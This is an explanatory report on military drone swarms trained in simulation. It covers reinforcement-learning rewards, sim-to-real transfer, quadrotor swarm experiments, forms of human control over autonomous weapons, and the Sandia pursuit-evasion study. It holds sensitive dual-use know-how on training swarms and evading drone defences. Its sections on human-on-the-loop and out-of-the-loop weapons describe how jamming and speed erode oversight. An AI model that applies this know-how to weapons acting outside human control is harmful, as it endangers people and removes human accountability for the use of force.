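# Military robot swarms trained in simulation: learned behaviour, deployment and human control

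## Swarms, learned behaviour and the path from simulator to robot

A military robot swarm is a group of drones, ground robots or boats that coordinate among themselves and take commands as a group, not one by one. Armed forces are developing swarms to search terrain, guard bases, wear down air defences and attack. In most robots, programmers have written the rules that govern movement and cooperation. In some newer ones, part of the behaviour is learned, which means that it results from training and nobody wrote it down as explicit rules. During training, a simulated robot attempts a task a very large number of times. A computer scores each attempt and adjusts the robot's software so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers then load the trained software onto a real machine.

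An engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do in a case nobody has tried, but she mostly has to run tests to find out what a trained neural network will do. What people can still decide, check or stop therefore depends on which parts of a military swarm were trained. In the groups of drones that armies field today, the trained part usually appears to be the software that recognises objects, while programmers still write the software that coordinates the aircraft.

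### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a robot swarm. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines swarms as "multi-robot systems within which robots coordinate their actions" towards a common goal, and allows for swarms of only two. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the audit office of the US Congress, sets the minimum at three. Coordination is harder to define than size. Haider and Schmidt (2022), two officers at a NATO-accredited centre, point out in *Defining the Swarm* that an outside observer cannot tell whether a group moves together through collective intelligence or through some other means of control. They would define a swarm by the coordinated behaviour that an observer can see. That suits an air-defence crew, which has to deal with the incoming machines however they are controlled. It is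 little help with questions about human control, which depend on how the swarm works internally. A stricter definition is more useful for those questions, one that requires the robots to exchange information or watch one another, and adjust to what the others do.

A drone light show fails this test because each aircraft follows a pre-planned path, and if one drops out, the others carry on as before. Even so, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, traces some visions of Chinese drone clouds over Taiwan to footage of such shows.

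Several drones under one operator are harder to classify as a swarm or not. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator switches between them with a click, taking manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. This is a useful drone group, but the ministry does not describe any drone responding to another. RUSI calls most of what now passes for swarming "single operator, multi-platform".

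Human commands can also enter a true swarm at different points, and UNIDIR distinguishes four arrangements. A person can instruct one robot that tasks all the others, or several leaders that each direct a squad. A person can also broadcast a goal to the whole group and leave each robot to work out its share, or call up a behaviour from a library stored on every robot.

### The autonomy stack

Engineers describe a robot's software as a stack of layers. Noorani, Serlin and colleagues (2025) divide the stack into perception, planning and control in *From Abstraction to Reality*, which covers a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A swarm adds a coordination layer, and "learned" means something different at each layer.

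Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A learned perception system is typically a neural network trained on a large set of labelled examples. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform is a clear military example. According to UA.News' *Ukraine is integrating AI platforms for identifying aerial targets during combat*, it holds more than 5 million frames in which people have marked the objects, and developers use them to train software that spots Shahed-type attack drones. Such tools perform narrow tasks. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) lists image recognition, target locking and guidance in the last stretch of flight among them, and notes that an operator generally still has to identify the target.

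Planning selects a course of action, such as a route or a manoeuvre. The Ukrainian route software does this, and the ministry describes it as calculation, with no mention of training. A learned planner uses a network that takes in the situation and outputs the next move, without a route-finding procedure written by a person. The air-combat agents that the US military has flown on a crewed fighter aircraft work this way.

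Control carries out the plan by setting motor speeds, steering or leg angles. Noorani and colleagues assign reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method explained below, mainly to control. They plan to test it on a four-legged robot that must cross grass, sand and mud, where a gait that worked in simulation may fail.

Coordination determines which robot does what. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, describes the simple method used by Russia's V2U attack drone. Each drone has wings of a different colour, and the colour fixes its place in the queue for targets. If the first drone misses, the second takes over its target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and lead those behind it to do the same. Because people wrote the rule, they can trace this failure. The American and Ukrainian products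 in the article use priority lists, orbits around a set area and automatic replacement of lost drones, all of which programmers can write by hand. Learned coordination, where training produces the division of labour, is still mostly experimental.

Emergence and utility functions can both be mistaken for learned coordination. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes the "boids" model, in which each simulated bird stays close to the others, avoids bumping into them and matches their speed. A flock emerges although none of these three rules mentions one, but a programmer wrote them all. A swarm with what UNIDIR calls a utility function weighs the costs and rewards of possible actions during the mission and takes the best. The terms resemble those of reinforcement learning, but a designer can write the whole calculation in advance, without any training.

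A learned target recogniser and a learned tactic differ even more, because testers can check only the recogniser's output against a right answer, such as whether an image contains a tank. They can count its mistakes on images that were not used in training, and an operator can look at the box it draws on the screen and disagree. Testers can only assess a tactic, such as splitting up to approach a vehicle from two sides, by running it against opponents and counting how often it works, and the result may not hold against other opponents. Tests showing that a drone recognises vehicles well therefore do not show how a trained group would manoeuvre.

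### Reinforcement learning, for one robot and for many

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the function (usually a neural network) that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. At each time step $t$ the simulator gives the policy an observation $o_t$, and the policy returns an action $a_t$. The simulator then advances one step and issues a reward $r_t$, a number that the designer has attached to the outcome. Training searches for the network settings $\theta$ that maximise the expected discounted reward:

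$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with settings $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that differs from run to run, such as starting positions, wind and sensor noise. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 200 steps away about 13%. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm uses the rewards, rather than examples of correct moves, to adjust $\theta$ slightly so that actions with better results than expected become more likely.

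An invented example shows how the reward affects the risks a trained drone takes. Suppose an interceptor drone earns 10 points for reaching its target and loses 5 for hitting a friendly drone. A direct route takes 100 steps and has a one-in-five risk of ending in a collision with a friendly drone. A detour takes 200 steps and is safe. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route is worth $0.366\times(0.8\times10-0.2\times5)\approx2.6$ points and the detour $0.134\times10\approx1.3$, so training will favour the direct route. It will favour the detour only if the designer sets the collision penalty above roughly 22 points. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how many friendly drones to risk for the sake of speed, though they may see it as a technical adjustment.

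With many robots, a common recipe gives every one of them a copy of the same policy. Robot $i$ acts on its own observation $o_t^i$, which covers only part of the scene, and the team shares one reward $R$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\right],\qquad a_t^i\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t^i)$$

The symbol $s_t$ stands for the full state of the simulated world, which no single robot can see. The simulator has this information, so during training a second network, the critic, can use it to estimate how well the team is doing and guide updates to the policy. Engineers then load the policy onto the robots without the critic. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Robots running the same policy behave differently because they sense different things. For example, the robot nearest an intruder may chase it while another moves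 to cut it off.

Training a swarm is harder than training a single robot. A shared reward does not show which robot's actions earned it, and each time the policy changes, the behaviour of every robot's teammates changes too. The trained policy also affects human control, because any weakness in it is present in every robot and a commander has no written group plan to read before launch.

### From the simulator to the field and back

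Development runs in a loop of eight steps. The division of labour below is the typical one, and it varies between countries and companies.

| Step | Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the simulator | Which physics, sensors, terrain and enemy tactics to model | The developer's engineers, from the military customer's requirements |
| 2. Choose the reward | What counts as success, and what a collision, a lost robot or a wrong target costs | The developer's engineers |
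| 3. Train | Which algorithm to run, for how long, and which resulting policy to keep | The developer's engineers |
| 4. Test in simulation | Which scenarios to run and what score is good enough | The developer's testers, sometimes with military evaluators |
| 5. Test with hardware | Where to fly or drive, within what safety limits, and which failures send the policy back | The developer and military test staff |
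| 6. Field | Whether to accept the system, then where, when and against what to use it | Senior officials, then commanders and operators |
| 7. Collect data | Which recordings to keep, who labels them and who may use them | Military units and the ministry that holds the data |
| 8. Retrain | When to change the policy and which tests to repeat | The developer's engineers, with testers and approving officials |

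Formal approval concentrates on the later steps, when engineers have already settled much of what the robots will do. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper from the engineers' professional body IEEE, traces human responsibility across a defence system's whole lifecycle. On that view, responsibility extends to the person who sets a collision penalty as well as the person who launches the drone.

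The sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and on real robots, arises between steps 4 and 5. Noorani and colleagues find it at every layer. Simulated cameras miss some of the lighting and weather that real cameras encounter. Simulated situations are more predictable than real ones, which leads to overconfident plans. Real tyres and road surfaces also grip differently from simulated ones. These errors combine, because a planner trained on clean information has to work with faulty camera data. Engineers can partly reduce the gap with methods such as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and sensors during training. Noorani and colleagues consider attempts to quantify the gap still mostly notional.

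Radio communication adds another gap between simulation and reality for swarms, since a simulator in which every message arrives on time doesn't reproduce real network problems. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

In steps 7 and 8, the software is updated with data from the war. Recognisers become less accurate as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so they need a steady supply of new images. This gives power to whoever owns the images. Ukraine, for example, lets British and Danish partners train models on its combat data inside Avengers Labs but does not let them download it. Retraining can also continue without the central laboratory. The news outlet РБК-Украина, in *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ*, describes tests at an air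 base in Uppsala in June 2026 with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. Field units kept training a model after losing their link to the laboratory, and synchronised the new data once the link returned. The model was a learned recogniser, not a learned tactic, but training it in the field moves retraining close to the fighting, where there is little time to repeat steps 4 and 5.

### Why armed forces want learned behaviour

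Schraagen (2024), writing on military uses of AI, gives the three usual reasons: jammed communications, faster decisions and scarce personnel. Jamming is the most pressing in Ukraine, because a drone with a remote pilot needs a radio link that the enemy can cut. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The study draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Manufacturers have an interest in high figures, but even a much smaller gain would explain the demand.

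Staffing is another reason for autonomy. Even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, The Straits Times notes, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. American planners are more concerned with speed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine gives the pace of future war and adversaries' progress in AI as reasons why US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

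All three are reasons for autonomy, but not specifically for learning, since a programmed drone also keeps flying when the link drops. The case for learning is limited to tasks where nobody knows how to write the rule, such as recognising a half-hidden vehicle or responding to an opponent who keeps changing his methods. Evidence from Ukraine strongly supports its use for recognising vehicles. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of about a kilometre in combat. However, its figures concern recognition and navigation, and do not show that learned group tactics would bring similar gains.

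### Autonomous weapons and the forms of human involvement

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. No international definition exists, and this one follows US policy as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It may change, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive it comes from.

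The definition depends on what the human does, not on how sophisticated the software is, so a weapon can be autonomous without any learned tactic. In Swedish trials in January 2026, РБК-Украина reports, a cheap attack drone with Scaleout's software identified possible threats and ranked them by priorities that people had loaded beforehand. It then directed its explosives at the top one, an armoured engineering vehicle, without a direct command from an operator. It needed only learned perception and a written list of priorities to do this. A cargo drone, by contrast, is not a weapon even if it learned every movement in training.

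People can be involved in a weapon's use of force in three main ways. In the first, which US policy calls "human in the loop", a person approves each attack. The operator selects the target, and the weapon may find its own way there, as some guided missiles do. Under the US wording, the operator can also select a "specific target group", so one approval can cover several targets. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces left engagement decisions to people.

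In the second, "human on the loop", the weapon can begin an attack by itself while a person watches and can halt it. The revised US targeting doctrine describes an expected move towards such systems, in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. To halt an attack, the person needs a working link and enough time, which jamming and speed take away. Jamming and speed are also two of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

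The third is to set limits beforehand. People fix the area, the duration and the permitted kinds of target, judge the situation and launch the weapon, which then runs without them. The US policy term for this is "human out of the loop", though people have made real decisions before launch. According to a second note from the Congressional Research Service (2026), the "human judgment" that US policy requires can consist of a person assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

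Swarms push commanders towards the third form. UNIDIR considers direct control of individual robots counterproductive and most likely impossible, so people have to steer the swarm as a whole. Limits on where and when the swarm operates still work under jamming, provided the robots can determine their position. Within those limits, the commander relies on a forecast of what the swarm will do. Part of that forecast can come from reading the rules if the swarm is programmed, but if its behaviour is learned, the forecast comes almost entirely from tests and is only as good as the match between the tests and the battlefield.

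## Swarm controllers trained in simulation and flown on small quadrotors

University laboratories have flown learned swarm behaviour on real machines for several years, and they publish enough detail to show which parts the policy learned and which parts people programmed. They mostly use quadrotors, small helicopters with four propellers, and often choose the Crazyflie, an open-source model that weighs about 30 grams. The drones in these tests carry no weapons and nobody jams them, so the results show how well a method works under good conditions.

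In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Huang and colleagues (2021) at the University of Southern California trained a swarm policy on simulated teams of eight quadrotors. They then flew a small version of the policy on up to eight real Crazyflies with no further training (zero-shot transfer).

### What each drone senses

In this set-up, the researchers' scenarios give each drone a goal position, and the goals together make up a formation. The policy has to fly the drone to its goal and keep it there without hitting the others. Training therefore produced the control layer, short-range planning and one part of coordination, collision avoidance, but not the division of labour.

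The policy takes in 54 numbers. Eighteen describe the drone itself: its position relative to the goal, its velocity, its orientation and how fast it is turning. The other 36 give the relative position and velocity of six neighbours. The policy uses six neighbours however large the swarm is, so the computation on each drone does not grow with the swarm. The output is four thrust settings, one per motor. There is no hand-written autopilot, so the policy also has to learn to keep the drone level.

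Neighbours are awkward inputs because they have no natural order. If a network has a fixed slot for "neighbour 1" and another for "neighbour 2", swapping two identical drones changes the input although nothing in the air has changed. The researchers compared four designs:

- A "blind" network received no information about neighbours. It got close to its goals but could not avoid collisions.
- A plain network received the neighbours as one long list. It failed to avoid collisions in most scenarios.
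- A "deep sets" network processed each neighbour in the same way and averaged the results, so order made no difference. It avoided collisions but stayed further from its goals.
- An "attention" network also combined the neighbours, but gave each one a weight that depended on the situation. It did best, most clearly when the drones had to crowd together.

The attention weights also allowed a limited check on what the policy responds to. When two pairs of simulated drones swapped places, one drone gave a weight of 0.61 to the neighbour on a collision course with it, compared with 0.33 if its three neighbours had been weighted equally. When the researchers set the neighbours' velocities to zero in the input, the weights became much more even, so the policy was evidently using the direction of approach as well as distance. This evidence comes from a single snapshot and does not predict what the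 drone will do next.

### The reward and the training

Leaving out some minor terms, drone $i$ receives this reward at every step of $\Delta t=0.01$ seconds:

$$r_i=-\lVert p_i\rVert\,\Delta t\;-\;5\,c_i\;-\;10\,\Delta t\sum_{j=1}^{6}\max\left(1-\frac{d_{ij}}{d_{\text{prox}}},\,0\right)$$

The first term penalises the drone's distance from the goal, $\lVert p_i\rVert$, in metres. In the second, $c_i$ equals 1 when a new collision begins and 0 otherwise. The third penalises the drone for coming too close to a neighbour. This penalty starts when the distance between them, $d_{ij}$, falls below $d_{\text{prox}}$, twice the size of the drone's frame, and grows as the distance shrinks. The minor terms discourage spinning, tilting and heavy use of the motors.

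The discount factor is 0.99 per step. Hovering one metre from the goal forever carries a total penalty of $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$ point, while an immediate collision carries a penalty of 5, so the policy will give up a good deal of accuracy to avoid one. But a collision two seconds away counts for only about 0.7 points, which gives the policy very little incentive to plan ahead.

Unlike in the usual method for training teams, each drone receives its own reward, and the critic uses only the same local information as the policy. This avoids having to divide credit for a shared reward among the drones, but nothing in training rewards a drone for helping the team.

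Training used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. One server simulated 4,608 drones at once, in teams of eight, and trained four policies on a billion steps each in under 19 hours. The four policies' training amounts to about 15 months of simulated flight. The scenarios included fixed shapes, formations that shrank or jumped across the room, and two groups that had to fly through each other to swap places. In a pursuit scenario, the team chased an "evader" that followed a preset curve and could not react, so the policies did not learn against an opponent.

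### Domain randomisation

A policy that trains in one exact simulator can come to depend on details that are wrong. Domain randomisation varies those details and trains for the average result:

$$J_{\text{DR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right]$$

The inner part is the usual training objective in a simulator with settings $\xi$, such as the drone's mass or the delay before its motors respond. The outer part averages this objective over many settings, which the engineers draw from a distribution $p(\xi)$ they choose.

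Suppose, as an invented example, that the motor delay on the real drone could be 0, 20 or 40 milliseconds. Two policies earn these rewards in the simulator:

| Policy | 0 ms | 20 ms | 40 ms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| Gentle | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

An engineer who simulates only the 20 ms delay will get the fast policy, which crashes if the real delay is 40 ms. If she makes all three delays equally likely, training favours the gentle policy. But if she gives the longest delay a probability of only 10% and splits the rest evenly, the fast policy scores higher, 7.8 to 6.7, so the way the drone flies depends on her guess about the hardware. Neither policy was trained with a 60 ms delay.

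Batra and colleagues randomised little in their simulator and did not vary the drone's mass. They added noise to the motors and to the drone's estimates of its own position, orientation and velocity, using noise levels measured on real quadrotors. When two simulated drones touched, the simulator gave both a random push and twist, because the outcome of a real collision depends on details such as whether the blades meet.

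*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes races between up to four real drones at up to 22 metres per second, and uses a more typical set of ranges. The team varied mass by 5% either way and thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, and added a random delay of up to 40 ms. These are narrow ranges around the properties of a drone the team had measured well. A military drone with a different battery, a heavier payload and a chipped propeller could easily fall outside them.

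Randomisation is one of several methods. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines it with measuring the real drone and copying its properties into the simulator, compensating for delays and modelling sensor noise. Before full flight tests, the real drone flies in an empty room while the computer feeds it virtual obstacles, so that hitting one causes no damage. The system is for single drones. If a swarm were tested this way, the drones could still collide with one another.

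### What stayed in the simulator and what flew

In simulation, drones using the attention policy of Batra and colleagues flew in tight formation, separated to let a moving ball through and then re-formed. In the pursuit scenario they exceeded 7 metres per second. Their project page shows swarms of up to 32 simulated drones, and the paper includes measurements for up to 128. Policies trained with eight drones did poorly in much larger groups until they were trained for another 200 million steps at the new size, which took about four hours.

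| Simulated drones | Collisions per drone per minute, without extra training | The same, after extra training | Average distance from goal, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.41 m |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.63 m |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.81 m |
| 64 | 5.36 | 0.29 | 1.12 m |
| 128 | 8.63 | 1.37 | 3.05 m |

Collision rates per drone make a large swarm look safer than it is. At 32 drones, a rate of 0.16 means that about five drones are involved in a collision every minute, while at 128 drones the number is about 175. The researchers attribute much of this to chain reactions, in which one collision knocks drones into others.

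In the real flights, four Crazyflies hovered close to a shared goal and followed it when it moved. Eight changed formation and, in another test, flew as two teams of four that swapped places. The moving obstacles, the fast pursuit and the larger swarms appeared only in simulation.

A Crazyflie's processor has 192 kilobytes of memory, too little for the attention network, so the researchers trained a tiny deep-sets version with about a thousand adjustable numbers for the real drones. It performed worse than the large networks in simulation, but well enough to fly. The simulated results therefore come from a different policy than the one that flew, and the collision rates in the table are weak evidence about the real drones. A motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room, measured every drone's position and velocity 100 times a second and supplied the data, so the drones did not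 sense their neighbours themselves.

Even so, the transfer worked, and the learned policy's advantages over a conventional controller explain why people pursue the method. The conventional controller kept each drone inside its own safe region. It reached about 1 metre per second in the place-swapping test, while the learned policy reached 4 and took shorter paths. Many conventional methods of this kind guarantee, under their assumptions, that drones will not collide. The learned policy is faster but has no such guarantee, because its training only penalised collisions.

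### Correcting a cheap simulator

The collision figures point to a practical problem with training larger teams. A detailed simulator has to compute every contact between drones, and there are a great many early in training. *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (Mednikov and Gal, University of Haifa, September 2026) moves the training into a simulator that needs less computation and corrects that simulator's physics. DARPA's programme instead trains in many crude simulators.

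The cheap simulator treats each drone as a point that accelerates in the direction it tilts. It leaves out drag and the effort of rotating a solid body. For the detailed simulator, the researchers use one that its developers fitted to measurements of physical Crazyflies. Schuck, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Crazyflow*, describe people using it to check swarm choreographies before flying them for real. The method then has four steps:

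1. A policy trained only in the cheap simulator flies there, and the researchers record its paths.
2. A simple hand-written controller flies a single drone along each path in the detailed simulator. No two drones ever fly together at this stage.
3. The researchers compare the two simulators moment by moment and train five small networks to predict the difference in acceleration. The average of the five predictions is the "residual". They cap its size and then freeze it.
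4. A new policy trains from scratch in the cheap simulator, which now adds the residual to every drone's acceleration at every step.

In symbols, the corrected acceleration is

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=a_{\text{cheap}}+\Delta a(p,v,\phi,a_{\text{cheap}})$$

where $\Delta a$ is the residual, and $p$, $v$ and $\phi$ are the drone's position, velocity and orientation. Suppose the cheap simulator predicts a sideways acceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared and the detailed one gives 2.2. The residual should then be −0.8. If nobody corrected an error of that size, after one second the drone would be 40 centimetres from where the policy expected it. In these simulators two drones collide when their centres come within 30.

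In the last step, a computer works backwards through a whole flight and calculates how each network setting affected the reward, rather than using trial and error in the usual sense. This is possible because the lightweight simulator consists of smooth equations. The resulting policy is still learned rather than written by a person.

Mednikov and Gal tested the method on four tasks, such as circling at a fixed radius or spreading out to assigned landmarks, with teams of 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18. The corrected policy earned more reward than an uncorrected one in all 24 combinations of task and team size. It also earned more than a policy trained from scratch in the detailed simulator in all but two combinations, both with teams of three.

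Surprisingly, training in the detailed simulator did worse than training in an approximate one, which the researchers attribute to crashes. With 18 drones, training from scratch produced between 60,000 and 100,000 crash events per run, and on some tasks the policy learned to avoid collisions so cautiously that it performed poorly. The strongest alternative to the corrected policy was trained first in the approximate simulator and then in the detailed one. It beat the corrected policy by about 22% with three drones, but by less than 1% with 12 or more.

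The savings also look large. About 32 single-drone flights, totalling five minutes, brought performance to within 10–15% of what the full set of calibration flights achieved. However, the rivals trained with one simulated team at a time, to mimic training with a single physical fleet, so a developer who can run thousands of copies of the detailed simulator in parallel has less to gain. The method would be most valuable if the calibration flights used a real drone, but nobody has yet shown that this works. Every flight in the study, including the single-drone ones, was simulated, and the detailed simulator had no sensor or motor noise.

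Some evidence suggests that a simulator with simple physics can be enough to train controllers for real aircraft. In *Back to Newton's Laws*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tuned the delays and drag in a point-mass simulator to match their drone, then trained a policy in it. They used the policy to fly six real drones through narrow gates with onboard cameras and no communication. The drones waited for one another and followed each other through, although the training objective contained no term for cooperation.

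If the drone changes, the correction has to change too. When Mednikov and Gal made the simulated drone 20% heavier or added wind, 20 new calibration flights and a short round of retraining recovered much of the lost performance. That would be convenient for a military user, but each round of retraining produces a new policy, so somebody would have to repeat the testing.

### Letting a feedback controller absorb the error

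Liu, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026), in *IDEA*, change what the policy controls rather than the simulator's physics. Their policy picks from a short list of moves, such as "ahead 20 centimetres" or "turn left 0.15 radians". A conventional feedback controller on the robot then measures its progress and keeps adjusting until it has completed the move, so the policy doesn't have to account for how slippery the floor is.

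The researchers derive a limit on how much performance such a policy can lose on a real robot:

$$\left|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}\right|\le\frac{\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between where a move ends in simulation and where it ends in reality, and $L_V$ is the most that the expected reward can change per metre of displacement. In tests, a 20-centimetre move came out 6 millimetres short, compared with 66 millimetres for a policy trained with domain randomisation. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $L_V$ is one point per metre, the most reward that could be lost is about 0.6 points, compared with 6.5 for the domain-randomised policy. Next to an obstacle, where a few millimetres can separate a clean pass from a crash, $L_V$ can be so large that this limit is of little use.

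The tests used two real ground vehicles, the smallest possible swarm, on four navigation tasks with ten runs each. In a maze, all ten runs with domain randomisation failed, five through collisions and five by running out of time. With the new method, two of the ten maze runs timed out. None of its 40 runs across all four tasks ended in a collision, though a true collision rate of up to about 7% could still produce that result.

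This is strong evidence against relying on domain randomisation alone, at least for these vehicles. Liu and colleagues suggest that it can only vary quantities already in the simulator, so it doesn't protect against effects the simulator lacks. A drawback of their design is that people have to write the list of moves in advance, which makes the robot's behaviour easier to follow but rules out fine manoeuvres. The obstacles also stood still throughout each run.

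### Sixteen drones, indoors and in woodland

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the strongest recent result on real drones. The team, at Sun Yat-sen University, flew up to 16 quadrotors, twice as many as Batra and colleagues, without retraining. They used Crazyflies indoors and their own larger drones in the open and in woodland without GPS.

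The researchers built the reward from reusable parts. Some apply to a drone and its surroundings, such as reaching a goal or missing a tree, and others to pairs of drones, such as keeping a set distance or matching speed. The researchers trained separate policies for passing through obstacles, racing, holding a formation and tracking, then froze them. A small network blends these policies from moment to moment, using the operator's command and the drone's own observations. The operator's choice of task therefore influences the blend but does not fully determine it. Early in training, the blending network follows the command closely; later, it relies more on what the drone senses.

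In the tests, eight Crazyflies flew through a corridor of gates, and 16 drones formed a series of letters. Eight drones exploring an area covered 97.7% of it within 50 seconds. When one drone in each of two subgroups failed partway through, the remaining drones covered 98.2%, and when a whole subgroup dropped out, the rest covered 91.1%. For exploration and patrol, a conventional planner assigned the drones regions or goals, and the learned policy controlled movement within the group. As in the work of Batra and colleagues, people or ordinary software set the swarm's task.

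In a race through gates at up to 2 metres per second, the gap between drones sometimes came close to the 5-centimetre collision threshold. Zhou and colleagues say they have not established formal safety guarantees for cases where sensing, communication or positioning degrades badly. They also fitted a simpler model to the policy's attention weights to try to explain how it weighs neighbouring drones. These weights are only one part of the policy, and the simpler model accounted for about 62% of their variation.

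### Gaps that only swarms have

A quadrotor pushes air downwards, so a drone flying beneath it loses lift. Testing drones one at a time cannot reveal this effect. The Crazyflies of Batra and colleagues recovered from it even though their simulator left it out. Geles and colleagues had two drones fly circles, with one half a metre above the other, and compared policies for the lower drone trained with and without a rough model of the airflow. Without the model, the lower drone's height varied with its position behind the upper one, whereas with the model it held its height and sped up to get ahead of the disturbed air. The residual of Mednikov and Gal takes in no information about teammates, which makes calibration easier but prevents the residual from learning this effect.

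Messages between drones are another source of error. A neighbour's reported position is already out of date when it arrives, and at a closing speed of 10 metres per second a delay of 100 milliseconds amounts to a metre. Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Liu and colleagues make the robots wait. Each one reports that it is ready, and a coordinating robot then gives the signal to move. This kept the two vehicles exactly in step but slowed them down. In the procedure as they describe it, a lost message would hold up the whole group, which is a serious weakness under jamming.
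- *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that predict forward to make up for the delay. They surrounded a target outdoors without colliding, although the target's position came from the same shared positioning system as their own.
- Five drones in *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) did without messages and relied on laser scanners. They flew through dense vegetation with no collisions.

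Drones that fly together without radio may still depend on outside equipment. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), two Crazyflies carried a load together without exchanging messages, but a motion-capture system told each one where the other was. The drones raced by Geles and colleagues relied on 42 motion-capture cameras and a desktop computer that ran their policies. The six Crazyflies in *LEARN* (2025) did all their sensing and computing on board and had almost no collisions, which makes *LEARN* a better guide to what could work outside a laboratory.

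Collision risk also tends to grow with the size of the team. Eight drones form 28 pairs that could collide, and 128 drones form 8,128. In simulated races between copies of the best policy from Geles and colleagues, drones completed an average of about 90% of the course when four raced, as in training, and 56% when eight raced. The increase in risk is not inevitable, since Zhou and colleagues report success rates of 96% or more in simulations with up to 100 drones. Their drones were commanded to keep set distances, whereas the racers all headed for the same gate at the same time. An attack by many drones on one target would be more like the race, although none of these studies tested one.

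Finally, a policy can rely too heavily on the behaviour of the partners it trained with. Geles and colleagues trained four policies together, and these learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking different lines around the track. When each policy raced against copies of itself, completion fell to about 60%. A military swarm could have the same problem if some drones missed a software update and flew alongside a policy they had never trained with. Geles and colleagues addressed this by training against a varied pool of opponents, including older versions of the policy and policies that ignored other drones. Averaged over simulated races with one to eight drones, the crash rate was 23%, compared with 78% for policies trained alone.

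## Pursuit and evasion between drones: the Sandia and Beihang experiments

In pursuit and evasion, one team of drones tries to reach a place or stay alive while another tries to catch it. Two institutions with defence links have studied this problem. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons and other security technology for the US government, trained evading drones by reinforcement learning and flew them against pursuers that followed a fixed rule. Beihang University in Beijing, which has close ties to China's military, simulated defenders modelled on hawks against attackers modelled on doves. Only the Sandia work offers evidence that drones learned a tactic, although popular accounts mention training in both cases.

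### Sandia's game of tag

Two pursuers guard a goal, and two evaders start about four metres away and try to reach it. The pursuers can accelerate harder, so an evader alone rarely gets through. Two evaders that cooperate can also lead the pursuers into each other. A pursuer is out of the game if it crashes into its partner or catches an evader.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Teaching drones to play tag*, the work could contribute to future systems that defend critical facilities against hostile drones. In the experiment, however, the trained drones are the attackers and the defenders follow a formula, so the results apply most directly to getting past a defence.

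The defenders' formula is a form of proportional navigation, a rule that engineers have long used to guide missiles. It rests on an observation familiar to sailors: if another ship gets closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. A pursuer wants a collision, so it turns whenever the bearing changes, and the faster the change, the harder it turns. The version in Llanes, Williams and colleagues, in *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a 2026 robotics conference, is

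$$a=N\,(V\times\omega)+a_{\perp},\qquad \omega=\frac{R\times V}{R\cdot R}$$

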